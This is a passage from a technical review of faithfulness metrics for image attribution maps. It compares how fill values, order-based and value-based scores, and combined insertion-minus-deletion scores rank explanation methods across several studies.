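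The existing fills that lowered the logits more also moved the images further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. When the ResNet50 received an image made only of fill, it confidently predicted a class for most of the fills tested. An image that looks empty to a person may therefore still contain evidence for some class to the network.

The measurements of removal and strangeness may not be independent, though. An unusual image can lower the logits even if the remaining pixels contain all the evidence a classifier needs. In the ROAD experiments, mean fill in LeRF order lowered the original network's accuracy much more than a retrained network's. A measure based on falling logits would count that drop as removed information. Some of the trade-off between removal and strangeness may therefore come from how the paper measures removal.

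A generative model could also fill the missing region with a realistic guess. Picard and colleagues reject this. They adapt a well-known problem about telling huskies from wolves, and imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so deletion removes the snow first. The generative model then uses the rest of the picture to paint the snow back, so the classifier's output stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. When deletion reaches the dog, the generative model covers it with more snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

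They also show two very different masks, one scattered at random and the other more structured, for which the generative model produced nearly the same picture. The two maps would get almost identical deletion scores, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. The neighbour-based fill in ROAD has a milder form of the same problem.

The husky example supports Picard and colleagues' view that a fill shouldn't depend on the image. But a fill that ignores the image will usually clash with it, since a patch of fixed texture in the middle of a snowfield is unlike anything in the training data. They acknowledge that making the fill independent of the image leads to the trade-off, and they leave open the possibility of better conditional fills.

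### An image that the network treats as empty

Their own proposal is a separate fill for each network. They look for an image that produces zero activation in the network's next-to-last layer, so that the final layer receives nothing and the logits contain only its bias terms. To find it, they use feature visualisation, a technique that starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it until the network's activations meet a chosen goal. Their version keeps the strength of each Fourier frequency fixed at the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases φ:

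φ* = argmin ‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

Here r contains the average frequency strengths, F⁻¹ converts frequencies back into an image, and h gives the activations of the next-to-last layer. Fixing the strengths keeps the image's mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of real photographs. The images generated this way for nine networks looked very different from each other, which supports the paper's point that no single image is empty for every network.

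On the ResNet50, the new fill removed more information than existing fills while staying closer to the training data. The paper plots this improvement but doesn't give its size in the text.

Some of that gain follows from the definition of the score. If the fill's activations are zero, its distance to the nearest training image is the length of the shortest activation vector in the training set, as Picard and colleagues note. This limits how far from the training images the score can place the fill, whether or not it resembles a photograph. The guarantee also covers only an image made entirely of fill. In deletion, most of the area under the curve comes from the early steps, when small pieces of fill sit inside a photograph, and a piece of an image whose activations are zero may still have an effect there.

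Two fill values that give the same model output can also lead to opposite rankings of attribution maps. In the two-pixel model, both (0, 0) and (−1, 3) give an output of 0, so both count as empty inputs. With (0, 0) as the fill, a map scores better if it ranks the second pixel first. With (−1, 3), the deletion curve is 1.6, −2.0, 0 if the first pixel is deleted first and 1.6, 3.6, 0 if the second is, so a map scores better if it ranks the first pixel first.

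An input image for ResNet50 has about 150,000 values, while the next-to-last layer has only about 2,000 activations, so many images presumably produce activations near zero in that layer. Picard and colleagues mention that the search for such an image isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. It would be useful to know whether images found from two different starting points give the same ranking of attribution methods.

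### Further tests in 2026

Several papers from 2026 compared fills on other networks and other kinds of image, mostly with fewer methods.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) found that their own method, Ra-NEM, scored higher than RISE, and RISE higher than Integrated Gradients, whether the fill was noise, zero or blur. They computed the insertion score minus the deletion score on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network for ImageNet. Ra-NEM scored 0.429 with noise, 0.466 with zero and 0.261 with blur. RISE scored 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.138, 0.191 and 0.160. RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur.

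This is a much easier test than one with eleven fills and more than 15 methods. Ra-NEM also had an advantage, because Møller and colleagues trained it to maximise this kind of score, with a fill drawn at random from the same three types. They treat a good insertion curve as equivalent to a good deletion curve, but "deletion" in their formula removes the least relevant pixels first. The equivalence is therefore between insertion and LeRF and doesn't cover ordinary deletion.

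Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Three of their fills were intensities: black and white, which they set far outside the range of real scans, and the lowest value in each image. They also used attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation and so needs no fill value. These are the deletion scores for a random order and four of the methods. (GMAR, another method, is missing because the paper gives two different values for it under attention masking.)

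| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement strategy, but the table gives only limited support for this. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM are the top two in every column, and where they swap places, the difference is well within the confidence intervals. The other two methods keep their order.

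The gap between the methods and chance changes much more. With black fill, the random order scores 0.355 and all four methods are within 0.01 of it. With attention masking, the random order scores 0.512 and the best methods score 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the black result to out-of-distribution artefacts. This is reasonable, since such dark patches seem to destroy the prediction wherever they are, but it is not a full explanation, because white fill was just as far outside the normal range and still separated the best methods from random removal. The model was also only 57% accurate on 116 test scans.

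In a third study, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found that switching from zero fill to blur fill reversed the order of four networks' deletion scores. They paired each network with an attribution method that suits its design and tested them on maps of silicon wafers, in which each position is background, a working chip or a defective chip. With zero fill, a small Vision Transformer with Attention Rollout scored 0.211, far better than the three other networks with Grad-CAM, which scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

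This compares combinations of network and method, so it isn't evidence about how methods rank on a single network. Wafer maps may also be unusually sensitive to blur, because a blurred fill produces values between those of a working chip and a defective one. Such values have no meaning, so Jia and colleagues resized the maps in a way that avoids them.

A metric's fill value may also favour attribution methods that use the same fill to compute their maps. RISE and occlusion, for example, compute theirs by covering parts of the image. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) reports that, on radar images of floods, changing the replacement value can make the same kind of method produce contradictory maps.

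*Learn to Rank* (2026), which presents a new attribution method for vision transformers, averages every metric over black, mean and blur fills. This makes it harder to choose a fill that favors the new method, but it doesn't make the score neutral. On a linear model, the average of the deletion scores for two fills equals the score for one fill halfway between them. In the two-pixel example, averaging the scores for the mean and black fills is the same as using a fill of −0.5, and gradient saliency ranks first.

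## Scores that read the order of pixels and scores that read their values

Two faithfulness metrics can rank the same attribution maps in opposite orders even if every attribution method is tested with the same fill value, the model has no interactions, and nobody retrains it, so no class information can leak through the mask. This can happen because some metrics depend only on the order of the values in a map, while others depend on the values themselves.

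### Two maps of an additive model

Suppose an additive model has three features. Replacing them with the fill lowers the output by 5, 4.8 and 1 respectively, in any order, so the output falls from 10.8 to 0. The correct map is (5, 4.8, 1). Map B, (100, 2, 1), ranks the features correctly but makes the first look 50 times as important as the second, when the two are nearly equal. Map C, (4.8, 5, 1), has nearly the right values but reverses the order of the first two features.

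| Map | Output during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Correlation with the true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (5, 4.8, 1) | 10.8, 5.8, 1.0, 0 | 4.40 | 1 |
| B: (100, 2, 1) | 10.8, 5.8, 1.0, 0 | 4.40 | 0.545 |
| C: (4.8, 5, 1) | 10.8, 6.0, 1.0, 0 | 4.45 | 0.996 |

B ties with the correct map and beats C on deletion, but on correlation C scores almost perfectly and B scores poorly. Insertion also ranks B above C (6.40 to 6.35), because insertion and deletion always give the same ranking on an additive model with one fill.

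Which result matters depends on what the map is for. B correctly shows which feature to look at first, while C picks the wrong one, though the loss from that mistake is only 0.2. But B is badly wrong about whether the second feature matters.

Deletion, insertion, MoRF and LeRF depend only on the order of the pixels, so they give B and the correct map the same score. Metrics that remove whole regions are a partial exception. IROF, a version of deletion that removes segments of the picture, ranks segments by the average attribution of their pixels, so squaring a map can change which segment it removes first.

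### Sensitivity-n

Faithfulness correlation and sensitivity-n both use the map's values. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the map's values for those features add up to the drop in output when the fill replaces all of them.

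For n = 1, each value has to equal the drop from removing that feature alone, which is what occlusion computes. When n is the total number of features, the values only have to add up to the total drop from the input to the reference, a property called completeness, which Integrated Gradients has.

Methods rarely meet the condition exactly, so the metric uses a faithfulness correlation over random sets of n features to measure how close they come. Ancona and colleagues used 100 sets.

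On an additive model, the correlation over all possible sets of n features is the same for every n below the total number of features. Map B gets 0.545 whether the sets contain one feature or two. So if a map's score changes with n by more than sampling noise, the features must interact.

When they do interact, the choice of n can reverse the ranking. The animal classifier from earlier gives 0.6 if at least one eye is visible and another 0.4 for the tail. These are the maps that satisfy sensitivity-n for it:

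| Set size | Drops in output | Map for (eye, eye, tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for either eye, 0.4 for the tail | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| 2 | 0.6 for both eyes, 0.4 for an eye and the tail | (0.3, 0.3, 0.1) |
| 3 | 1.0 for everything | any map that adds up to 1, such as the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |

The map for n = 1 ranks the tail first, and the map for n = 2 ranks it last. Each map has a correlation of 1 at its own set size and −1 at the other's. Ancona and colleagues show a similar effect on a photograph, where occlusion with small grey patches gives scattered maps and only large patches bring out the main subject.

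### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made two changes to this idea. They replaced the correlation with a squared error, and they allowed any random change to the input rather than only the removal of a set. Let I be the random vector that the test subtracts from the input, and let aᵢ be the map's value for feature i. Then

infidelity = average over I of ( Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )²

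The sum is the drop that the map predicts, and the rest is the drop that occurs. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

The formula multiplies each value by the size of the change, so it suits a map of rates, such as the gradient. Ancona and colleagues call such maps local. In a global map, such as gradient times input, each value is already the feature's whole contribution. In their example, a model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The local map is (1.05, 10). For someone who puts 1,000 into the first investment and 50 into the second, the global map is (1,050, 500), which ranks the investments in the opposite order. Yeh and colleagues warn that the two kinds of map should be compared separately.

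On a linear model, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 whatever the change I is. This differs from deletion, where the best map for the two-pixel model depended on whether the fill was average or black. On other models, the choice of I determines which map is best, as Yeh and colleagues prove for several cases:

- If I is a tiny change to one feature, the best map approaches the gradient.
- If I removes one feature completely, the best map, multiplied by the input, is occlusion.
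- If I removes random sets of features with a particular weighting of set sizes, the best map, multiplied by the input, gives the Shapley values.

The choice of I can therefore bias infidelity towards a method in advance, much as the fill value can bias a deletion test. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, since it lets them derive new attribution methods by choosing I, but it is a drawback when someone uses infidelity to compare existing methods.

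Infidelity also depends on the scale of the map's values. On the additive model, using a version of the formula for global maps and removing one feature at a time, B scores about 3,011 and C scores 0.027. Multiplying every value in the correct map by ten would give it a score of about 1,324. To avoid this, Gevaert and colleagues follow Yeh and colleagues and multiply each map by the constant β that best fits it to the output changes. B then scores 7.66, and C stays at 0.027.

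Because β can be negative, a benchmark that uses this version can't detect a map with all its signs wrong. The map −C, which ranks the features in reverse order, gets the same 0.027 as C, although its correlation with the true effects is −0.996 and its deletion score of 6.35 is close to the worst possible, 6.40.

The table shows which changes to a map leave each score as it was.

| Change to every value | Deletion and insertion | Sensitivity-n | Infidelity without β | Infidelity with β |
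|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 10 | same | same | changes | same |
| Add a constant | same | same | changes | changes |
| Square (all values positive) | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Reverse the sign | changes | changes | changes | same |

Sensitivity-n ignores an added constant because every set has the same number of features, so every sum rises by the same amount.

Other value-based scores multiply the image by the map, and a nearly uniform map called Fake-CAM can exploit this.

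### Different pictures with the same deletion score

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, took a map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, for a ResNet50 trained on the bird photographs of CUB-200. They multiplied its values by a constant and applied a softmax, which keeps the order of the pixels but concentrates the map as the constant grows. The maps range from a broad glow to a small spot, but all have the same deletion and insertion scores because those scores use only the order of the map's values.

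They then proposed two scores that use the map's values. Deletion correlation runs an ordinary deletion test and correlates each region's value in the map with the drop in output at the step that removes it. Insertion correlation instead uses the rise in output at the step that restores the region to a blurred image. Their results for the ResNet50 are below.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Deletion correlation | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion correlation |
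|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.36 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Activation map | 0.0362 | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.09 |

RISE is far ahead on deletion correlation but only fourth on deletion. The Spearman correlation between those two columns is 0.20, so scoring by pixel order and scoring by pixel values rank the methods differently. The correlation between the two insertion columns is 0.89, though both figures are rough because there are only six methods.

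The insertion correlations are all close to zero, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that the maps reflect each region's impact no better than random values would. The shape of the insertion curve could also explain these low correlations. Insertion scores between 0.16 and 0.27 mean that the output stays low for most of the run and rises late, when the test is adding regions with low values. The largest rises then coincide with the smallest values, regardless of how much those regions would have contributed on their own. This could also explain why the insertion correlation ranks the methods in almost the same order as plain insertion. A score that uses the values but tests them along a single removal order still depends on that order. Sensitivity-n avoids this by drawing its sets at random.

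Some later work reports both kinds of metric. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) attributes a language model's output to parts of its input. One of its metrics removes the k highest-scoring parts and measures the fall in log-probability. The other tests how well the sum of the scores in any set of parts predicts the effect of removing that set.

### Which metrics agree in large comparisons

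If the distinction between order and values explained most of the conflict, order-based metrics should agree with one another, as should value-based metrics, and the two groups should disagree. We can check this against three comparisons, which differ in scale and design.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps (random noise, a Sobel edge detector and a fixed Gaussian blob in the middle of the picture). They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with another ResNet-50. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of maps that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

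In their study of eight datasets, discussed earlier, Gevaert and colleagues added sensitivity-n and infidelity to the removal tests and correlated the scores across images. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. Its image part covers three datasets and three networks.

The first two comparisons give the idea limited support. On ImageNet, Stassin and colleagues found agreement between two value-based metrics, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, which correlates a feature's value with the drop from removing it. Their τ was 0.82 on the ResNet-50 and 0.73 on the VGG-16, so they put 60 and 57 of the 66 pairs of maps, respectively, in the same order. On CIFAR-10, two order-based metrics, pixel flipping (a form of deletion) and selectivity (which removes patches),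 agreed with a τ of 0.79. But no pair of faithfulness metrics agreed significantly on all three combinations of network and dataset.

Gevaert and colleagues also found weak correlations between the removal tests and the value-based metrics. Differences in coverage and noise could contribute to this, in addition to the use of values. Their deletion test stops at 15% of the pixels, while sensitivity-n and infidelity cover the whole map. Sensitivity-n is also noisy on large pictures. A correlation from 100 random sets has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero, and real maps often score close to zero.

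Gevaert and colleagues measured the noise by computing the score 100 times for each of 256 images. A version that removes random sets of segments instead of pixels had a much higher signal-to-noise ratio on large photographs. If half the variance in a metric is noise, its correlation with any other metric can't exceed about 0.71, so some low correlations may not reflect real disagreement between the metrics.

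LATEC's published rankings allow a more direct check because they give each method's rank under each metric, combined over datasets and networks. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the rankings from three order-based and three value-based metrics.

| | Insertion | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
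| Insertion | | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Pixel flipping | | | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness correlation | | | | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Faithfulness estimate | | | | | 0.41 |

The order-based metrics form a cluster, with an average correlation of 0.78. The value-based metrics don't form one, because their average correlation is 0.30 with one another and 0.32 with the order-based metrics.

Part of the low agreement between faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate comes from three attention-based methods that work only on transformers. Faithfulness correlation ranks them 15th to 17th, while faithfulness estimate ranks them 4th to 8th. Without them, the correlation between the two metrics rises from 0.26 to 0.65, closer to the agreement that Stassin and colleagues found on convolutional networks. But the value-based metrics still agree with one another only about as well as they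 agree with the order-based ones (0.52 and 0.51 on average).

Not every metric that uses the order belongs to the first cluster. IROF and ROAD both remove features in order of importance, but their correlations with deletion are −0.02 and −0.18. ROAD uses a different fill, and IROF removes segments rather than pixels. Guided Backpropagation ranks first on faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, second on pixel flipping and last on ROAD. ROAD conflicts most with sufficiency, which checks whether images with similar maps also get the same predicted class. Their correlation is −0.74, and the top method on each ranks 16th or 17th on the other.

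Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks under the 11 faithfulness metrics vary significantly less than random ranks would. Averaged over the 14 methods that are not attention-based, the ranks did so in 44% of the combinations of dataset and network, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The figure was 100% for Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs, but 11% for Score-CAM and 0% for occlusion.

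In the combined ranking, Expected Gradients is first on insertion but eleventh on both sufficiency and infidelity. The metrics disagreed by nearly the same amount across networks and datasets, so a researcher can't avoid the disagreement by choosing a standard network or dataset.

Agreement between metrics also doesn't show that they are right, and the dummy maps in Stassin and colleagues' experiment help check whether they are. Pixel flipping and selectivity ranked the random map well on the ResNet-50. Monotonicity, which checks whether the output keeps rising as features are added back in order of increasing importance, ranked the Gaussian blob best on one dataset and worst on another. No faithfulness metric, including those that use values, ranked all three dummies near the bottom on every network and dataset.

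Random noise may rank well for the same reason that scattered grey squares lowered accuracy more than covering the important patches did in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Another approach keeps the deletion and insertion tests and adds a penalty for wrong values. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) do this with Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*. They base it on a principle they call proportional sensitivity, which says that a feature's attribution value should be proportional to the change the feature causes in the output.

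An insertion run then produces two curves. The model response MR(k) is the output after k steps, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1 and adjust so that it never falls. The density response is the share of the map's total that the test has used so far:

DR(k) = Σ_{i≤k} |aᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |aᵢ|

If the values are proportional to the effects, the two curves coincide. The penalty is the gap between them, |MR(k) − DR(k)|. MAS insertion subtracts this penalty from the model response at each step and averages the result. MAS deletion adds it, because a lower deletion score is better. The insertion scores on the additive model are as follows.

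| Map | Insertion, rescaled | Average penalty | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (5, 4.8, 1) | 0.593 | 0 | 0.593 |
| B: (100, 2, 1) | 0.593 | 0.148 | 0.456 |
| C: (4.8, 5, 1) | 0.588 | 0.005 | 0.583 |

(For B, the first step would fall slightly below 0, and MAS clips it to 0.)

MAS separates B from the correct map and ranks C above B, as the correlation does. Walker and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph of a warplane. Left Integrated Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses only the early part of the path from the reference input, had an insertion score of 0.992, and Guided Backpropagation had 0.975. The Left Integrated Gradients map is noisier, so its penalty was larger (0.183 against 0.067) and its MAS score was lower (0.809 against 0.908).

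They report that MAS is on average four times as sensitive to changes in a map as existing insertion and deletion scores, twice as consistent, and 1.6 times as stable when the fill changes. They tested it on a ResNet-101 and a Vision Transformer, using ImageNet and the satellite images of RESISC45.

To test sensitivity, they added a constant or random noise to the maps and measured how far the score curve moved. Adding a constant can't change the older scores, so they got 0 in every test, while MAS got between 20 and 28. With added noise, the gain from using MAS was uneven. On ImageNet, the insertion figure rose only from 14.17 to 14.65 with the ResNet-101, but from 3.43 to 9.84 with the Vision Transformer.

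These figures count movement in either direction, so they don't show whether the score moves the right way. For example, adding 50 to every value of map B raises its MAS insertion score from 0.456 to 0.533. The rise is reasonable here because the constant makes B less lopsided, so an added constant doesn't always make a map worse.

Consistency was measured by having each metric rank three maps on 5,000 images and computing Krippendorff's alpha (higher means more consistent). On ImageNet with the ResNet-101, alpha was 0.479 for plain insertion and 0.634 for MAS insertion. With the Vision Transformer, it was 0.128 and 0.491. Stability was measured by comparing rankings before and after a change of fill. When random values replaced black in deletion on the ResNet-101, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.369 for the plain score and 0.680 for MAS.

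These gains are real, but they are weak evidence that MAS measures faithfulness better. The density response is computed from the map alone, so a score made only of it would rank methods the same way for every fill. That score would probably also rank them consistently from image to image, because some methods always give noisier maps, yet it would contain no information about the network.

Walker and colleagues chose the three maps because they look very different, and on the ResNet-101, MAS consistently ranked the cleanest one, Guided Backpropagation, first. Gevaert and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers and found that Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed rather similar, which is some reason to doubt MAS for consistently ranking it first.

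Interactions also make proportional sensitivity impossible to satisfy in general. In the animal classifier, the map with 0.6 for one eye, 0.4 for the tail and 0 for the other eye has no penalty on insertion, because adding the features in that order raises the output by those amounts. On deletion, the same map has an average penalty of 0.3. For example, removing the first eye changes nothing, although the map gives it 60% of the total. MAS therefore corrects the failure to account for attribution values on additive models, but its insertion and deletion scores can still conflict on other models.

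No one seems to have independently tested the three reported gains, but *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses MAS as one of its evaluation scores. It replaces pixels with a Gaussian-blurred copy of the image, whereas Walker and colleagues replace deleted pixels with black by default, so the deletion figures in the two papers are not comparable.

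## Combining deletion and insertion into one score

Because deletion and insertion can conflict, papers often also report the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* calls this difference DiffID, while *Learn to Rank* and Møller and colleagues call it faithfulness. Others subtract the MoRF score from the LeRF score. This gives the same number if all the runs use the same fill value and continue until every feature has been removed or inserted, because the insertion curve is then the LeRF curve in reverse.

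### What equal weights do

On an additive model with one fill value, the insertion and deletion scores add up to the same total T for every map. Insertion minus deletion is then 2 × insertion − T, or equally T − 2 × deletion, so it ranks maps the same way as either score alone. The difference can change the ranking only when insertion and deletion rank maps differently.

In the three-feature model with two interchangeable eyes, a and b, and a tail, c, the order a, c, b scored better on insertion and c, a, b scored better on deletion. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives 0.65 − 0.65 = 0.00 for a, c, b and 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 for c, a, b, so c, a, b ranks higher. This ranking depends on the weights. If insertion counted twice as much as deletion, both orders would get 0.65, and with any more weight on insertion, a, c, b would rank higher.

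So the equal weighting needs a reason. I can see two good ones, and both require the same fill value in the two runs.

A random order has an expected difference of 0 between its insertion and deletion scores on any model. This is because any k features present are a random set, whether insertion has restored them or deletion has left them, so the two curves have the same average height. Reversing an order flips the sign of its difference. Neither score has such a reference point by itself, which makes it hard to say whether a deletion score of 0.15 is good.

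The other reason involves Shapley values. Suppose features interact only in pairs. Feature i contributes its own amount mᵢ, and the pair i, j contributes a further mᵢⱼ when both are present. The Shapley value φᵢ is mᵢ plus half of every pair effect that involves i. At step k, the insertion image contains the top k features and the pairs within them, and the deletion image contains the other features and the pairs within those. Pairs split between the two groups appear in neither image, and their two halves cancel in the Shapley values as well. This leaves

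I(k) − M(k) = Σ φᵢ over the top k features − Σ φᵢ over the rest

Ranking the features by Shapley value therefore gives the highest difference. In the three-feature model the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the tail ranks first. This result holds only when deletion and insertion are weighted equally.

This argument is decent but has limits. Interactions among three or more features don't cancel completely, and the softmax creates interactions among all the features. It also depends on the assumption that people want the Shapley order. Someone who needs to know which evidence the model can't replace has reason to use deletion alone.

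*Spectral Integrated Gradients* gives another reason for subtracting, which is that it cancels the biases from altering the images. This works if the output lost because an image looks strange depends only on how many pixels hold the fill. The deletion and insertion runs each pass through every amount of fill once, so the total loss is the same in both. If the loss also depends on which pixels hold the fill, some of it can remain in the difference. When deletion uses grey and insertion uses blur, as in the original *RISE* code, the losses differ and needn't cancel at all.

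### The symmetric relevance gain and its retest

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed the difference as a remedy for dependence on the fill value in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They had found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the fill. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the LeRF score minus the MoRF score:

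SRG = LeRF − MoRF = insertion − deletion

Picard and colleagues accept that it achieved some stability in those tests, but they found much less of it in their own.

SRG can settle a conflict between two removal orders under one fill, but the two-pixel linear model from the discussion of fill values shows why it can't remove the dependence on the fill in general. With the mean colour as fill, gradient times input gets an SRG of 0.13 and gradient saliency gets −0.13. With black as fill, they get −0.53 and 0.53. The winner changes because, on any linear model, SRG ranks maps in the same order as deletion, and the best deletion order changes with the fill.

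For their retest, Picard and colleagues computed SRG for 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, reusing the explanations from their insertion test on the ResNet50. The ranking still changed with the fill. They describe SRG as just as unstable as deletion and insertion, which can't be literally true because the same paper finds insertion much steadier than deletion. They plot the rankings without giving a correlation, so it isn't clear where SRG falls between the two.

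They explain the discrepancy by the choice of fills. On their plot of information removal against strangeness, the fills in the earlier tests all remove little information and keep the images close to the training data. This explanation is plausible because gentle fills presumably have more similar effects, so a ranking has less reason to change between them. But the retest also used more attribution methods, and a ranking of 12 methods can change in more ways than a ranking of six. Separating the two causes would require running the original six methods on the harsher fills.

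### Winning the difference without winning both parts

Papers from 2026 often present the difference as the main result. The table shows four comparisons in which the method with the best difference didn't have the best score on both deletion and insertion. The two ImageNet rows come from *Learn to Rank*, and the other two from *Spectral Integrated Gradients*.

| Network and images | Winner on the difference | Insertion (best rival) | Deletion (best rival) | Share of the weight on deletion at which it still wins |
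|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | AHA, refined | 0.608 (TIS, 0.609) | 0.126 (TIS, 0.170) | above 3% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | AHA, refined | 0.608 (Grad-CAM, 0.627) | 0.158 (Grad-CAM, 0.275) | above 14% |
| VGG16, flowers | SIG | 0.3856 (EIG, 0.3860) | 0.0631 (BIG, 0.0596) | 27% to 81% |
| ResNet18, pets | BIG | 0.6228 (SIG, 0.6237) | 0.0766 (SAMP, 0.0661) | 3% to 90% |

*Learn to Rank* introduces AHA, a network that learns to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. AHA's refined version adjusts itself for three steps on each image. TIS scores a transformer's patches by leaving out subsets of them. SIG (from *Spectral Integrated Gradients*), BIG, EIG and SAMP are relatives of Integrated Gradients that take different paths from the reference input to the image. The ImageNet scores are for the class the network predicted.

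The last column follows from the scores. The usual difference, insertion minus deletion, gives each score half the weight. All four winners stay first over a wide range of weights, so the equal weighting does little harm here. The flowers result is the least secure. SIG beats EIG by only 0.3224 to 0.3218, and EIG would rank first if deletion had a quarter of the weight.

In these comparisons, the method with the best difference between insertion and deletion scores commonly isn't the best on both. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* tests ten methods on nine combinations of network and dataset. The method with the best difference also had the best score on both insertion and deletion in two combinations, on insertion only in four, on deletion only in one, and on neither in two.

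Insertion influences these results more than deletion because its scores vary more. In all nine cases, the gap between the best and worst insertion scores was 1.4 to 4.6 times as wide as the gap for deletion. In *Learn to Rank*, deletion scores varied more on the ConvNeXt, ranging from 0.158 to 0.378, while insertion scores ranged only from 0.543 to 0.627. So the same formula gives insertion more influence in one paper and deletion more in another. Both papers report the deletion and insertion scores alongside the difference, so readers can check which has more influence.

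### Maps trained to maximise the score

If a high difference guaranteed faithfulness, a method that maximised it directly should also do well on other tests. Møller and colleagues tried this with Ra-NEM, which attaches a small second network to the frozen classifier under study. The second network takes the classifier's hidden layers as input and outputs a map.

In each training step, the procedure picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and rewards the second network if the classifier still gives its original class a high probability. The average of this reward over all k is the insertion score. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so the procedure adds random noise to the map before choosing and uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradients.

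Ra-NEM and eight other methods were evaluated on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Deleted pixels were set to zero, and insertion started from a blurred image. The table compares Ra-NEM with RISE and Integrated Gradients.

| Measure | Better | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, average over four networks | higher | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.374 |
| Share of the image replaced before the class changes, ResNet50 | lower | 0.168 | 0.242 | 0.313 |
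| Share of the image replaced before the class changes, ConvNeXt | lower | 0.212 | 0.438 | 0.532 |
| Change in the map after small changes to the image | lower | 0.152 | 0.362 | 1.298 |
| Correlation with the map after the network's weights are randomised | near 0 | 0.051 | −0.017 | 0.016 |

The other measures are weak evidence of faithfulness, although these results look good. Counting how much of the image must be removed before the class changes is a deletion test scored differently, and it fills the removed areas with zero, which was also used in Ra-NEM's training. The measure in the fourth row would give a perfect score to a method that returned the same map for every image.

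The last row comes from a standard check that randomises the classifier's weights and looks at whether the map changes. It should change, because a map that stays the same can't depend on what the classifier learned. Møller and colleagues take the low correlation as a sign that Ra-NEM hasn't learned a shortcut, such as outlining the object. I don't think it rules this out, because Ra-NEM takes its input from the classifier's hidden layers, and random weights would scramble that input. A second network that had learned to outline objects from those layers would presumably also draw a different map.

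The Ra-NEM paper leaves out tests that use the attribution map's values, such as faithfulness correlation, because training shapes only the order of the pixels. It acknowledges that these values don't reflect the actual fall in the classifier's output.

Ra-NEM didn't get the best score on every classifier, even though it was built for this score. On VGG16 it got 0.395 and came fifth, behind RISE at 0.532 and three others. On the ResNet50 it got 0.607 against 0.568 for RISE, but five further training runs with the same settings scored lower, between 0.581 and 0.602. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes marks the wrong area because it predicts the map in one pass, whereas most of the other methods test the classifier's output on each image.

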